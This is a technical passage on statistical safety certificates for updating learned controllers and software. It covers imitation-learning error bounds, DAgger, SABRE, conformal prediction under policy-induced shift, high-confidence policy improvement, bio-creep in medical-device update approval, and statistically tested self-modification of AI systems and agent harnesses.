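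Most of that total comes from the fixed unknown, but the gusts' share grows with each rollout. Over ten rollouts that each start upright, the bound is 0.01 + 10 × 0.0021 = 0.031, and the gusts account for about two thirds of it.

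## When a new rule changes the data it will face

A certificate computed from one controller's rollouts covers only the situations that this controller brings about. Suppose stiff gains keep the pendulum's lean within 2 degrees, and the engineer records 1,000 of their rollouts. A gentler set of gains would choose an acceptable torque in 99.9 per cent of the recorded situations. But the gentler gains may let the pole lean by 8 degrees, and the recordings contain no leans of that size, so the 0.1 per cent error rate may not hold once these gains control the pendulum. An argument that carries this rate forward from one set of gains to the next therefore fails at the first update.

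SafeOpt avoids this problem because it treats the safety margin as a fixed function of the gains, and choosing new gains doesn't change that function. The problem arises when the certificate is an error rate over a sample of situations, since the rule helps to determine which situations occur. Researchers call the change a policy-induced distribution shift. Let d be the total variation distance between the old and new situations, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Then

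$$\Pr_{\text{new}}[\text{error}]\le\Pr_{\text{old}}[\text{error}]+d$$

The same inequality applies when a software update is used on different tasks than it was tested on. If the new gains produce only leans that never occurred before, d is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

### How copying errors grow

Imitation learning trains a new rule, the copy, to act like an old one, the expert. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the copy chooses a different action from the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets, averaged over the T steps of a rollout. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the copy's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

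To see why, let ε_t be the copy's error rate at step t of the expert's rollouts. Until its first mistake, the copy has acted exactly like the expert and so has met the same situations. The chance that the first mistake happens at step t is therefore at most ε_t. After that mistake, the copy may be somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case it pays the full cost at step t and at every later step. This gives

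$$\text{extra cost}\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t=T^2\varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the copy makes a mistake in at most 10 per cent of rollouts, but a mistake can raise a rollout's total cost by as much as 100, so the bound is 10. If the errors are spread evenly over the steps, the first sum gives 5.05. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes the quadratic growth as unavoidable in general and cites an example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts a sequence using its own previous prediction as input. With the same ε and T, his formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes.

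The bound grows with the square of T because it includes the cost of every step after the mistake. If the expert never causes a violation, the copy can cause one only after a mistake, so the probability that a rollout contains a violation is at most Tε, or 0.1 here, which is linear in T.

### Training on the copy's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues propose DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects data from the copy as well as from the expert. It first trains a copy on the expert's rollouts. Then it lets the copy act, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the copy reached, adds these answers to the earlier data and trains a new copy on all of it. After N iterations it returns the copy that did best in validation.

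The benefit comes from measuring ε on the copy's own situations. Imagine a rollout in which the copy acts for the first t steps and the expert takes over afterwards. Increasing t by one changes a single action, in a situation that the copy itself brought about. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert handles the rest, then replacing the expert step by step gives

$$\text{extra cost}\le u\,T\varepsilon$$

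With u = 1 and the same ε and T as before, the bound is 0.1 instead of 10. If a single mistake knocks the pole over and every later step has a cost of 1, u can be as large as 100, and the bound is 10 again. DAgger therefore helps most when the expert could recover from the copy's mistakes.

The comparison of 10 with 0.1 also assumes the same ε in both cases. DAgger's copy has to imitate the expert in a wider range of situations, including awkward ones, and a simple model may do this less accurately.

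The proof that DAgger reaches a low error on its own situations uses online learning theory. It measures each copy's error on rollouts the copy has not yet been trained on. For suitable error measures, training on all the data so far makes the average of these errors approach the error of the single best rule in hindsight. If the average is low, at least one copy has a low error on the situations it creates. The number of iterations needed grows roughly in proportion to T if each iteration has unlimited data.

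If the error at each step is at most 1, the bound for finite data holds with probability 1 − δ and includes an extra term of √(2 ln(1/δ)/n), where n is the total number of rollouts. With δ = 0.05, reducing this term to 0.01 takes about 60,000 rollouts, and reducing it to 0.001 takes about 6 million. Ross and colleagues suggest that a sharper analysis might show that far fewer are enough.

The guarantee covers the best controller in the sequence, so an early one may still crash. In one experiment, DAgger trained a controller to steer a kart in a racing game from the screen image, with a human as the expert. The track floats in space, and the game puts the kart back whenever it falls off. A controller trained only on the human's laps didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. DAgger's controller never fell off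 after 15 iterations of one lap each. A real car would need a simulator or a supervisor for the first few iterations.

DAgger can also let the expert choose each action with some probability β while it collects data. This makes the early iterations safer, but the data come from a mixture of two drivers. The mixture behaves like the copy alone unless the expert acts, so its distribution differs from the copy's by at most Tβ. With T = 100, the difference is at most 0.1 when β is 0.001. If β is 0.5, the expert almost certainly acts at some point, and the bound gives no information about the copy driving alone.

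### Counting whole rollouts instead of steps

The quadratic bound uses an error rate per step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead use the probability ρ that the copy and the expert disagree at least once in a rollout. The two meet the same situations until they first disagree, so for a deterministic expert ρ is the same whichever of them is in control, and there is no shift to correct for. If the total cost of a rollout is between 0 and C, the copy's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most Cρ.

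A simple case shows why the length of the rollout drops out. Suppose the engineer has n rollouts of a deterministic expert and a list of M deterministic rules, one of which is the expert's own. The engineer picks a rule that agrees with the expert at every step of every rollout. A rule that would disagree somewhere in more than a fraction ρ of rollouts passes this test with probability at most (1 − ρ)^n, as in the calculation for clean trials. By the union bound over the list, the chance that any such rule passes is at most M(1 − ρ)^n, which is below δ if

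$$\rho\ge\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million rules and δ = 0.05, about 1,700 rollouts are enough for a ρ of 0.01, whether a rollout has 100 steps or 100,000.

Foster and colleagues prove a similar result for copies that may choose their actions at random. They train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a rule for giving a low probability to the expert's action. Summed over the data, this loss measures how likely the rule was to produce the recorded rollouts, so training fits the distribution of whole rollouts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the extra cost is at most 8C ln(2M/δ)/n. If the cost is 1 for a rollout with a violation and 0 otherwise, then with a million rules and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 rollouts are enough to limit the increase in violation probability to one percentage point. The bound from the standard earlier analysis had an additional factor of T.

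The result assumes that the expert's rule is on the list and that every step uses the same rule or rules with shared parameters. If each step has its own rule, ln M grows in proportion to T and the extra factor returns, though DAgger can still help. For shared rules, Foster and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general, even if it can question the expert during its own rollouts. The kart experiment doesn't contradict this, because a human driver's steering is very unlikely to match any linear function of the image exactly, which the result assumes. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison may not account for such mismatches.

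With continuous actions, a copied torque almost never equals the expert's exactly, so the probability of some disagreement is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Even a small difference in torque can eventually make the pole fall. Suppose the lean would grow by 5 per cent per time step without control, and the expert's torque removes 15 per cent, so the lean shrinks by 10 per cent per step. A copy with a weaker gain removes only 4 per cent, so the lean grows by 1 per cent per step. If the expert's recorded leans never exceed 0.01 degrees, the two torques differ in effect by at most 0.0011 degrees per step on the recorded data. Yet starting from 0.01 degrees, the copy's pole passes 15 degrees after 735 steps, or about seven seconds. Demonstrations that include large disturbances would reveal the weak gain, since at a lean of 5 degrees the difference is 0.55 degrees per step.

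Errors do not always grow in this way. Foster and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, and the copy's performance relative to the expert did not get worse with longer rollouts.

### The worst case over every rule still judged safe

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) guards against the shift by covering all the rules the learner might choose next. In one example, a cleaning robot must not fall down the stairs or run over electrical cords. Between episodes, the owner labels actions as safe or unsafe in situations the robot has seen. The robot also has one policy known to be safe, such as standing still.

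Their algorithm, SABRE, starts with a class of candidate safety functions and keeps only those that agree with every label. An action counts as safe only if all the remaining functions classify it as safe. A state is unknown if the remaining functions disagree about any action there. The robot uses only the trusted policy or policies whose actions all count as safe. If the true safety function is in the class and the labels are correct, the robot is certain never to take an unsafe action, so the safety guarantee has no δ.

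The shift therefore affects the robot's usefulness but not its safety. A good policy may often lead to unknown states, where the robot must use the trusted policy instead. Let U be the highest probability, over all truly safe policies, of meeting an unknown state in an episode of H steps. If the reward is at most 1 per step, the best policy the robot is allowed to use falls short of the best safe policy by at most HU.

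To make U small, SABRE works in epochs. At the start of each epoch, it fixes the set of policies it currently classifies as safe. It then uses a reinforcement learning algorithm to find the policy in this set that is most likely to reach an unknown state, runs that policy for a number of episodes, collects labels, and repeats the search. Once even the policy most likely to reach an unknown state rarely does so, the same is true of every other policy in the set, so any of them can be the next policy.

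However, new labels enlarge the set by adding policies that the epoch did not cover. The proof handles these policies by induction, showing that after n epochs, every truly safe policy meets an unknown state within its first n steps with probability at most nε/H.

**Base case.** The first state doesn't depend on the policy, so exploring with any policy covers it for all of them.

**Inductive step.** Take any safe policy π and construct a cautious version of it, which acts like π wherever the labels from earlier epochs settle what is safe and uses the trusted policy elsewhere. This version belongs to the set that SABRE explores in epoch n. By the inductive hypothesis, π meets an unknown state in its first n − 1 steps with probability at most (n − 1)ε/H. Otherwise, the two policies have acted identically and reach the same nth state. Exploration in epoch n has reduced the cautious version's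 chance of meeting an unknown state to at most ε/H. Adding the two gives

$$\frac{(n-1)\,\varepsilon}{H}+\frac{\varepsilon}{H}=\frac{n\,\varepsilon}{H}$$

For a five-step episode with ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.02 after the first epoch, 0.04 after the second and 0.1 after the fifth.

This requires a lot of exploration. Running a policy long enough halves that policy's chance of meeting an unknown state, but another policy may reach different unknown states. The theorem therefore assumes that a limited number of policies together visit everything that any other policy visits. If the environment has 21 underlying states, 21 policies are enough, and the formula gives 1,512 rounds of exploration per epoch for ε = 0.1, each with many episodes. Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a small simulated task of this size with 7,000 episodes in total, fewer than the theory requires. SABRE still found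 a nearly optimal policy, took no unsafe actions, and requested labels for about 0.2 per cent of the state–action pairs it encountered.

The safety guarantee depends just as heavily on the model class containing the true safety function, which Bennett and colleagues acknowledge as a major limitation. Suppose the class contains only functions of the form "unsafe within some distance of the stairs". A safe label at 60 cm and an unsafe one at 20 cm certify the whole floor beyond 60 cm and leave everything in between unknown. If an electrical cord lies beyond 60 cm, the true function is not in the class, and the robot will drive over the cord. A richer class is more likely to contain the true function, but more of its functions then agree with the labels, so more states remain unknown. A single wrong label also undermines the guarantee, because it permanently eliminates the true function.

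### Conformal prediction and why an update breaks it

SABRE assumes that the safety of an action in a given state is fixed. This is hard to justify for a car among pedestrians, because pedestrians respond to how the car drives. Conformal prediction, a common tool for such cases, uses past prediction errors to build a set that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability.

Suppose the car predicts a pedestrian's path at each crossing, and the engineer has recorded 99 crossings. Each crossing's score is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any time. Conformal prediction assumes that the next crossing is exchangeable with the recorded ones, which means that all orderings of the 100 crossings are equally likely. This holds if the crossings are independent and come from the same distribution. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places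 in the ranking, so with probability at least 0.9 it is no larger than the 90th smallest recorded score. For N recorded scores and a tolerated violation probability α, the rank to use is (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The car can use this score as the radius of a tube around the predicted path and stay outside the tube by the required distance. The method needs no kernel, norm bound or noise distribution. Because each score is the largest error over a whole crossing, the guarantee covers all time steps jointly, without a union bound.

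A policy update breaks exchangeability. A small radius lets the car pass closer to pedestrians, and those who used to walk straight on may now step aside. The new crossings no longer follow the distribution of the recorded ones, so the old radius may be too small. Recording new crossings gives a new radius and therefore a new plan, which changes the pedestrians' behaviour again.

### Enlarging the radius before each update

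Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, handle this loop by limiting how much the pedestrians can react to a change of plan. An episode in their method is a whole iteration, not a single rollout. The method starts from a safe seed, a radius r₀ so large that the first plan is safe with probability at least 1 − α. In their example r₀ is 2 metres. Each episode j then has three steps:

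1. The car executes plan π_j many times, and the engineer records the pedestrians' paths.
2. The engineer computes a radius q_j from these recordings by conformal prediction. It is valid for plan π_j only.
3. The engineer enlarges the radius to allow for the reaction to the next plan:

$$r_{j+1}\ge q_j+\beta\,\lVert\pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\rVert$$

Here ‖π_{j+1} − π_j‖ is the largest change in the car's controls at any time step, and β limits how far a pedestrian's path can move per unit of that change. This resembles SafeOpt's expansion rule, with plans in place of gains and β in place of the Lipschitz constant. Since each episode collects new data, a false certificate in one episode doesn't make the next one false.

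The new radius depends on the new plan, which in turn depends on the new radius. One solution is to try different radii and solve the planning problem for each until the inequality holds. A cheaper one assumes that the plan changes by at most L_U per metre of radius. With κ = βL_U below 1, the smallest radius that is sure to be large enough, when q_j is at most r_j, is

$$r_{j+1}=\frac{q_j+\kappa\,r_j}{1+\kappa}$$

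For r_j = 2 metres, q_j = 0.8 metres and κ = 0.25, the next radius is 1.04 metres. If the recordings give 0.8 metres again, the following radius is 0.85 metres. When q_j is larger than r_j, a similar formula increases the radius.

### The number of rollouts per update

Ordinary conformal prediction averages over the recorded data as well as the next crossing. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want a guarantee that holds with confidence 1 − δ_j over the recordings, so they compute the radius at a stricter working level:

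$$\bar\alpha_j=\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_j)}{2n_j}}$$

where n_j is the number of rollouts in the episode. The working level must be positive. For α = 0.1 and δ_j = 0.01, this requires more than ln(100)/(2 × 0.1²) = 230 rollouts for every update. With 1,000 rollouts the working level is 0.052, so the radius is the 948th smallest score and not the 900th.

| Rollouts per update | Working level, δ_j = 0.01 | Working level, δ_j = 0.05 |
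|---|---|---|
| 200 | none | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 0.052 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.085 | 0.088 |

The minimum of 231 is specific to this formula. If the engineer takes the largest score as the radius, the scenario approach's formula for sampled noise errors applies, and 44 rollouts are enough for the same α and δ_j. But the largest of 44 scores can be a much larger radius than necessary.

### Results with pedestrians and quadcopters

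In the first case study, a simulated car drives past a pedestrian who moves away from it, more strongly as it gets closer. The predictor omits this reaction by design. The settings were α = 0.1, δ_j = 0.05 and 1,000 rollouts per episode. The radius shrank from its large initial value to about 0.78 metres, the planner's objective value improved, and the pedestrian stayed inside the tube often enough to meet the 90 per cent target.

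Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compared this with a version that recalculates the radius in each episode but does not enlarge it. In that version, the pedestrian almost never stayed inside its tube in the early episodes. This is probably because the first plan keeps the car far away, so the pedestrian hardly reacts and the recorded errors are small, and the next plan then brings the car much closer. Two other versions, which kept the first calibration throughout, had a radius of about 0.54 metres and also lost almost all their coverage. A pedestrian who leaves the tube doesn't necessarily collide with the car, but the safety guarantee no longer applies.

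In the second study, one simulated quadcopter flew among five others, with 200 rollouts per episode. The working level was therefore 0.013, which makes the radius the third largest of 200 scores. The radius fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre within five episodes. There were no collisions, but the three comparison methods had none either. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves and reacted little to changes in the plan, so the study is a weak test of the enlargement step. The study also used κ = 0.6, although the theorem showing that the radius converges requires κ below 1/3.

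The way the method handles the five neighbours also weakens the formal guarantee. It computes a separate radius for each neighbour and uses the largest, with the stated aim of covering all five at once. Each radius allows its neighbour a 10 per cent chance of leaving the tube, so by the union bound the chance that at least one leaves could be as high as 50 per cent. Scoring each rollout by the largest error over all five neighbours would bring that limit back to 10 per cent. In the simulation, coverage still stayed above 90 per cent.

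The method depends heavily on β. The formula for β adds up the possible reactions over all time steps, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that β can grow exponentially with the length of the rollout. In the pedestrian example, with 50 steps and a separation of at least 0.8 metres, the formula gives a β of roughly 190, so changing the car's velocity by 1 centimetre per second would add 1.9 metres to the radius. They suggest estimating β from the steepest change observed between different plans, which gives a much smaller number. As with estimates of SafeOpt's Lipschitz constant, this is safe only under further assumptions, and the estimate adds its own failure probability to δ_j.

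### Per episode or joint

The safety theorem guarantees, for each episode separately and with confidence 1 − δ_j, that a rollout of the new plan is safe with probability at least 1 − α. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add up the δ_j over episodes only for their results on convergence and cost. If δ_j is 0.05 for each of 20 episodes, the sum is already 1.

The larger obstacle to a joint guarantee is α, the violation probability allowed in every rollout, including those that collect the data. In the pedestrian study, the theorem allows an average of 100 violations in the 1,000 rollouts of a single episode. A smaller α doesn't solve this, because certifying it without a model takes at least about ln(1/δ_j)/α rollouts. Whatever α is, the theorem therefore allows an average of at least about ln(1/δ_j) violations during data collection, which is 4.6 for δ_j = 0.01. A union bound over the data collection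 for one update is thus vacuous at any useful confidence, even if every certificate is true.

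## Testing each update before adopting it

The methods described so far restrict where a new rule can come from. SafeOpt, for instance, takes only small steps from gains already judged safe. Another approach allows proposals from any source, whether an engineer, a search algorithm or the learning system itself. Safety then depends on a statistical test that each proposal must pass before it is adopted. By the union bound, the probability that any of the tests errs is at most the sum of their error probabilities.

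### Judging a new rule from the old rule's data

Testing a new controller by running it exposes the machine to the failures that the test is meant to prevent. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, instead use recorded rollouts of the old controller. They correct for the shift in situations by giving more weight to the rollouts that the new controller would have produced more often. If R is the score of a rollout, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, its weighted score is

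$$R\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where π(a | s) is the probability that a controller takes action a in situation s. The expected value of the weighted score equals the new controller's expected score. The calculation needs no model of the machine, because the machine responds to an action in the same way whichever controller chose it. If R is 1 for a rollout without a violation and 0 otherwise, a lower bound on the expected score is also a lower bound on the probability of a safe rollout.

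Suppose the old controller chooses a firm or a soft correction with equal probability at every step, and the new one would choose the firm correction with probability 0.6. A ten-step rollout with seven firm corrections and three soft ones gets the weight 1.2⁷ × 0.8³, or 1.8. The variance of the weights grows with rollout length, from about 50 after 100 steps to about 10⁵¹ after the pendulum's 3,000 steps, so no feasible number of rollouts would give a useful bound. If the new controller chose the firm correction with probability 0.505 instead, the variance after 3,000 steps would be only 0.35. The method therefore suits short rollouts or small changes. It also needs an old controller that acts partly at random. If the old controller never takes some action that the new one uses, the estimate is too low, which errs on the safe side.

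Thomas and colleagues compute the lower bound in three ways. A concentration inequality, similar to Hoeffding's, makes no false assumptions but needs a lot of data. Student's t-test and the bootstrap, which resamples the data to imitate sampling error, need less data but are only approximately valid. In a simulation of a car that has to build up speed to get out of a valley, the concentration inequality could certify an improvement with 900 rollouts, or 400 with a more careful search for candidates. Methods based on the bootstrap needed as few as 50.

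The search for a candidate must not use the test data, because that would amount to testing many candidates, and when 100 unsafe sets of gains are tested, some pass. The method therefore uses a fifth of the rollouts to choose one candidate and tests that candidate on the rest.

Their incremental algorithm, Daedalus, repeats this process and requires each candidate to perform at least as well as the initial policy. It bounds the probability of a false approval by δ at each iteration. The 2015 paper mistakenly gives a bound of 2δ over any number of iterations. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects this to kδ for k iterations. With δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 1 at the twentieth iteration. The formula for independent tests would give 0.64 after twenty iterations, but the iterations share training data, and Thomas leaves open whether the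 formula still holds.

Repeated testing also uses up data. Daedalus discards its test rollouts after each adoption, because they have influenced which policy collects the next data. The version used in the experiments keeps them, so later tests have more data, but old test results can influence the choice of new candidates. Thomas and colleagues argue that this bias is small compared with how conservative the concentration inequality is. The rate of false approvals was zero in two of their three test problems and below 0.6 per cent in the third, while the permitted rate was 5 per cent.

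### How tolerated losses add up

Daedalus compares every candidate with the same initial policy. If an approval rule instead compares each version with the previous one and tolerates a small loss, the losses can add up. Suppose a diagnostic program starts with an accuracy of 90 per cent and each update may lose at most one percentage point. After 20 updates the accuracy can be 70 per cent, even if every test result was correct. A smaller δ doesn't prevent this, because δ limits only the chance of an incorrect result.

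In drug trials, this gradual decline is called bio-creep, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same risk for software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration, which had until then approved only locked algorithms, proposed letting manufacturers deploy agreed kinds of updates without a new review each time.

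Their simulations measure sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable if it loses no more than 5 points on either measure and improves at least one. In one simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the approved version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measures swapped roles with each new proposal. Approving two consecutive proposals therefore lowers both measures by 1.25 points. The table gives averages over 50 runs of 200 time points.

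| Approval rule | Updates approved | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 8.9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| Compare with the original version | 1.2 | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Compare with every approved version, shared error budget | 1.0 | 77.8% | 78.1% |

Comparing each update with the last approved version lost about 7 points on both measures. If each update must be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and the tests are right, no approved version can be more than 5 points below the best earlier one on either measure. Comparing only with the original is weaker because later updates can undo earlier gains. In a simulation where the proposals alternated between improving and deteriorating, that rule ended with both measures at 74.9 per cent, while the rule in the last row reached 79.9 per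 cent. Comparing with the last approved version reached 80.1 per cent, so bio-creep depends on what the developer proposes.

The rule in the last row limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 within any window of 15 time points, so it allows an expected total of more than two over all 200. Feng and colleagues chose a finite window because an unlimited one leaves too little of the error budget for later tests. The rule's caution can also reduce performance when updates are good. In a simulation where every proposal was a large improvement, specificity averaged 75.3 per cent over the run under this rule and 79.0 per cent when every update was approved automatically.

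All these results assume that the patients and data sources stay the same. In another simulation, the proposed updates were worse than the approved version on average but better at certain times. The cautious rule ended with a specificity of 63.2 per cent, compared with 77.2 per cent for software that never changed. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

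Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposes letting the software decline to make a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss. The approval procedure learns how readily to approve updates and keeps the average expected loss below that fixed loss plus a chosen margin. The procedure still requires a known limit on how much the population can change between periods.

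### A statistical test in place of a proof

Requiring a strict improvement removes the tolerated loss. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are rarely available for systems that learn from noisy data. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test in a framework they call Statistical Gödel Machines, first published in October 2025 and revised in 2026. The procedure has five steps:

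1. Any method proposes changes and may screen them on development data.
2. The procedure freezes one candidate, the current version, the score and the test.
3. It opens a numbered attempt and reserves an error probability α_k for it before seeing any test data.
4. It compares the two versions on fresh data and adopts the candidate only if the test passes.
5. It records the attempt, including any failure, and continues from whichever version is now in place.

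The α_k must sum to at most δ. Then, by the averaging argument and union bound described earlier, with probability at least 1 − δ, every change the procedure adopts is a true improvement. If the score and the task distribution also stay the same, the quality of the current version never falls.

The test works like a series of bets on the candidate. Let X_i be the candidate's score minus the current version's score on the i-th test task, a number between −1 and 1, and choose a fraction λ, say 0.2. The procedure computes

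$$E_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+\lambda X_i)$$

and accepts the candidate once E_n reaches 1/α_k. If the candidate is no better than the current version, E_n is a supermartingale, so by Ville's inequality it ever reaches that level with probability at most α_k. The procedure can therefore check the result repeatedly during the test. If every task gives X_i = 1, a test at level 0.05 accepts after 17 tasks. With α_k = δ/[k(k+1)] and δ = 0.05, the tenth attempt has a level of 0.00045 and needs 43 such wins in a row.

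The certificate covers only what the procedure held fixed. For example, testing one trained model doesn't show that the training method will produce good models in the future.

Wu and colleagues tried the procedure on a program that computes integrals by dividing a range into intervals. Versions of the program differ in the number of intervals they use, and a version's score is the share of 36 integrals it computes to within a set tolerance. Each run had 40 rounds, and each round proposed a finer or coarser division. The method that used only screening adopted a proposal if it did better on eight randomly drawn tasks. The other methods tested proposals that passed this screen on up to 1,024 further draws. Each row covers 2,000 runs.

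| Tolerance | Method | Runs with a non-improving change | Final score | Evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 0.001 | Test at 0.05 each time | 0 | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | Test with shared budget | 0 | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| 0.0001 | Screening alone | 0 | 61.0% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | Test at 0.05 each time | 0 | 61.0% | 859 |
| 0.0001 | Test with shared budget | 0 | 61.0% | 1,021 |

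At the looser tolerance, every run with a non-improving change included at least one that lowered the score. The test with a shared budget prevented these errors, but it used about nine times as many evaluations and raised the final score by less than two points.

### Where the shared budget did not help

At the stricter tolerance, screening alone made no errors and reached the same final score, so the test only tripled the number of evaluations. Testing every candidate at 0.05, without dividing a budget, is simpler. It also made no errors at either tolerance and needed fewer evaluations than dividing the budget. The experiment therefore supports testing on more data, but it does not show that dividing the budget is useful. The task is also so small that a program could evaluate all seven versions and pick the best.

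In the synthetic experiment described earlier, separate tests at 0.05 let through a non-improving change in 3.35 to 3.95 per cent of runs. The shared budget reduced this to between 0.15 and 0.20 per cent, but at least 98.7 per cent of the reduction came from runs in which the only errors were changes with no effect on the score. Even with separate tests, at most one run in 2,000 adopted a harmful change.

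The shared budget also rejected more useful changes. When the largest possible improvement per change was 0.25, it accepted an average of 5.0 improvements per run, compared with 5.4 for separate tests. When the largest was 0.10, it accepted 0.32 compared with 1.30, so the final score rose only a quarter as much. Whether the shared budget is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error can do. If a useless change does no harm, the engineer loses more from missed improvements than from errors, but each change to a robot in service may carry risks that the score doesn't measure.

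Wu and colleagues also ran the whole procedure on an image classifier. They first compared the classifier with a retrained version on 25,000 random draws. The new version alone was right on 3,941 draws and the old one alone on 954, so the procedure adopted the new version. Accuracy on separate images rose from 65.4 to 77.4 per cent. The second candidate scored 0.4 points higher on the development data, but it alone was right on 401 draws and the current version alone on 405, so the procedure rejected it. With only two attempts, this run shows that the procedure is workable but gives almost no information about its error rate. In the revised paper, they also no longer count several earlier training results as certified improvements, because the confidence bounds don't support this.

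Both attempts drew their test images from the same fixed pool of 49,968. The test remains valid for accuracy on that pool because each attempt makes new random draws. After many attempts, though, a system might learn to do well on these images without improving on others.

### Why a shrinking budget stalls progress

The power of a test is the probability that it accepts a candidate that is better than the current version. Wu and colleagues calculated the power for a slightly better candidate, which wins on 55 per cent of tasks and loses on the rest, with at most 512 tasks per test. They also calculated the highest power any test could have with the same number of tasks and the same α_k.

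| Attempt | Level α_k | Power of the test used | Highest possible power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any attempt, no shared budget | 0.05 | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| 1 | 0.025 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40 | 0.00003 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

At the tenth attempt, the procedure rejects this improvement more than 95 per cent of the time. Even the best possible test would miss it 85 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues tried a mixture that included smaller bets, which suit small improvements, but its power at the tenth attempt was only 1.7 per cent.

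The loss of power comes from combining a shrinking α_k with a fixed number of tasks. Their formula for a simpler test, based on Hoeffding's inequality, shows how many tasks are enough to find an average improvement of μ with power 1 − β:

$$n>\frac{2}{\mu^2}\Big(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\Big)^2$$

For μ = 0.1 and a power of 80 per cent, this is about 1,800 tasks at level 0.05, 3,270 at the tenth attempt and 4,540 at the hundredth. The number grows slowly, so the procedure can keep finding improvements of the same size if each test can use more data than the last. The size of the improvements matters far more. Halving μ quadruples the number of tasks, and a system that is already good tends to have only small improvements left.

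If the amount of evidence per attempt stays limited, progress eventually stops altogether. Wu and colleagues prove this under two conditions. The α_k must have a finite sum δ, and there must be a constant C such that no possible test result is more than C times as likely for the real candidate as for one with no effect. A test that accepts a useless candidate with probability at most α_k then accepts the real one with probability at most Cα_k, so the expected number of acceptances over an unlimited run satisfies

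$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number of accepted updates}]\le C\,\delta$$

This is finite, so with probability 1 the procedure accepts only finitely many updates. Suppose each attempt uses 20 tasks, every result is a win or a loss, and no candidate improves the average by more than 0.1. Then C is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, and with δ = 0.05 the expected number of updates the procedure ever accepts is at most 0.34. With 512 tasks and no limit on the improvement, C is 2⁵¹², so the theorem still applies but the bound is too large to help predict when progress will stop.

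The theorem doesn't mean that every safe procedure must stop improving, because it doesn't cover tests that use more and more evidence or methods that use the same evidence for several decisions. An engineer can also choose a weaker guarantee. For example, Feng and colleagues describe a rule that regains part of its error budget whenever it finds a clearly superior version. The rule limits the ratio of bad approvals to superior versions found, so it tolerates more bad approvals when it finds more superior versions.

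### Agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools

Many AI agents consist of a fixed language model and a harness, the prompts, code and tools that surround the model. Some agents now modify their own harness in response to failed tasks. A change that fixes those failures may also make the agent worse at tasks it used to handle.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, give a condition for adopting such a change. Let Z be the share of tasks that the current agent fails, L the gain in the overall score from those tasks, and d a limit on the average size of the change in score on the other tasks. Then

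$$\text{overall gain}\ge L-(1-Z)\,d$$

Suppose an agent fails 20 per cent of its tasks, and a new harness solves three in ten of those, so that L is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If the average change on the other tasks is at most 0.05, the overall gain is at least 0.06 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.02. The validation rule estimates these quantities from sampled tasks, subtracts an allowance for estimation errors, and accepts the change only if the result is still positive.

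Each accepted update then has a guaranteed gain, and these gains add up just as the tolerated losses do in bio-creep. After ten updates with a guaranteed gain of 0.01 each, the agent's expected score is at least 0.1 higher, unless one of the estimates was wrong. The probability that at least one was wrong is at most the sum of the error probabilities over all steps, including those where the agent adopted nothing.

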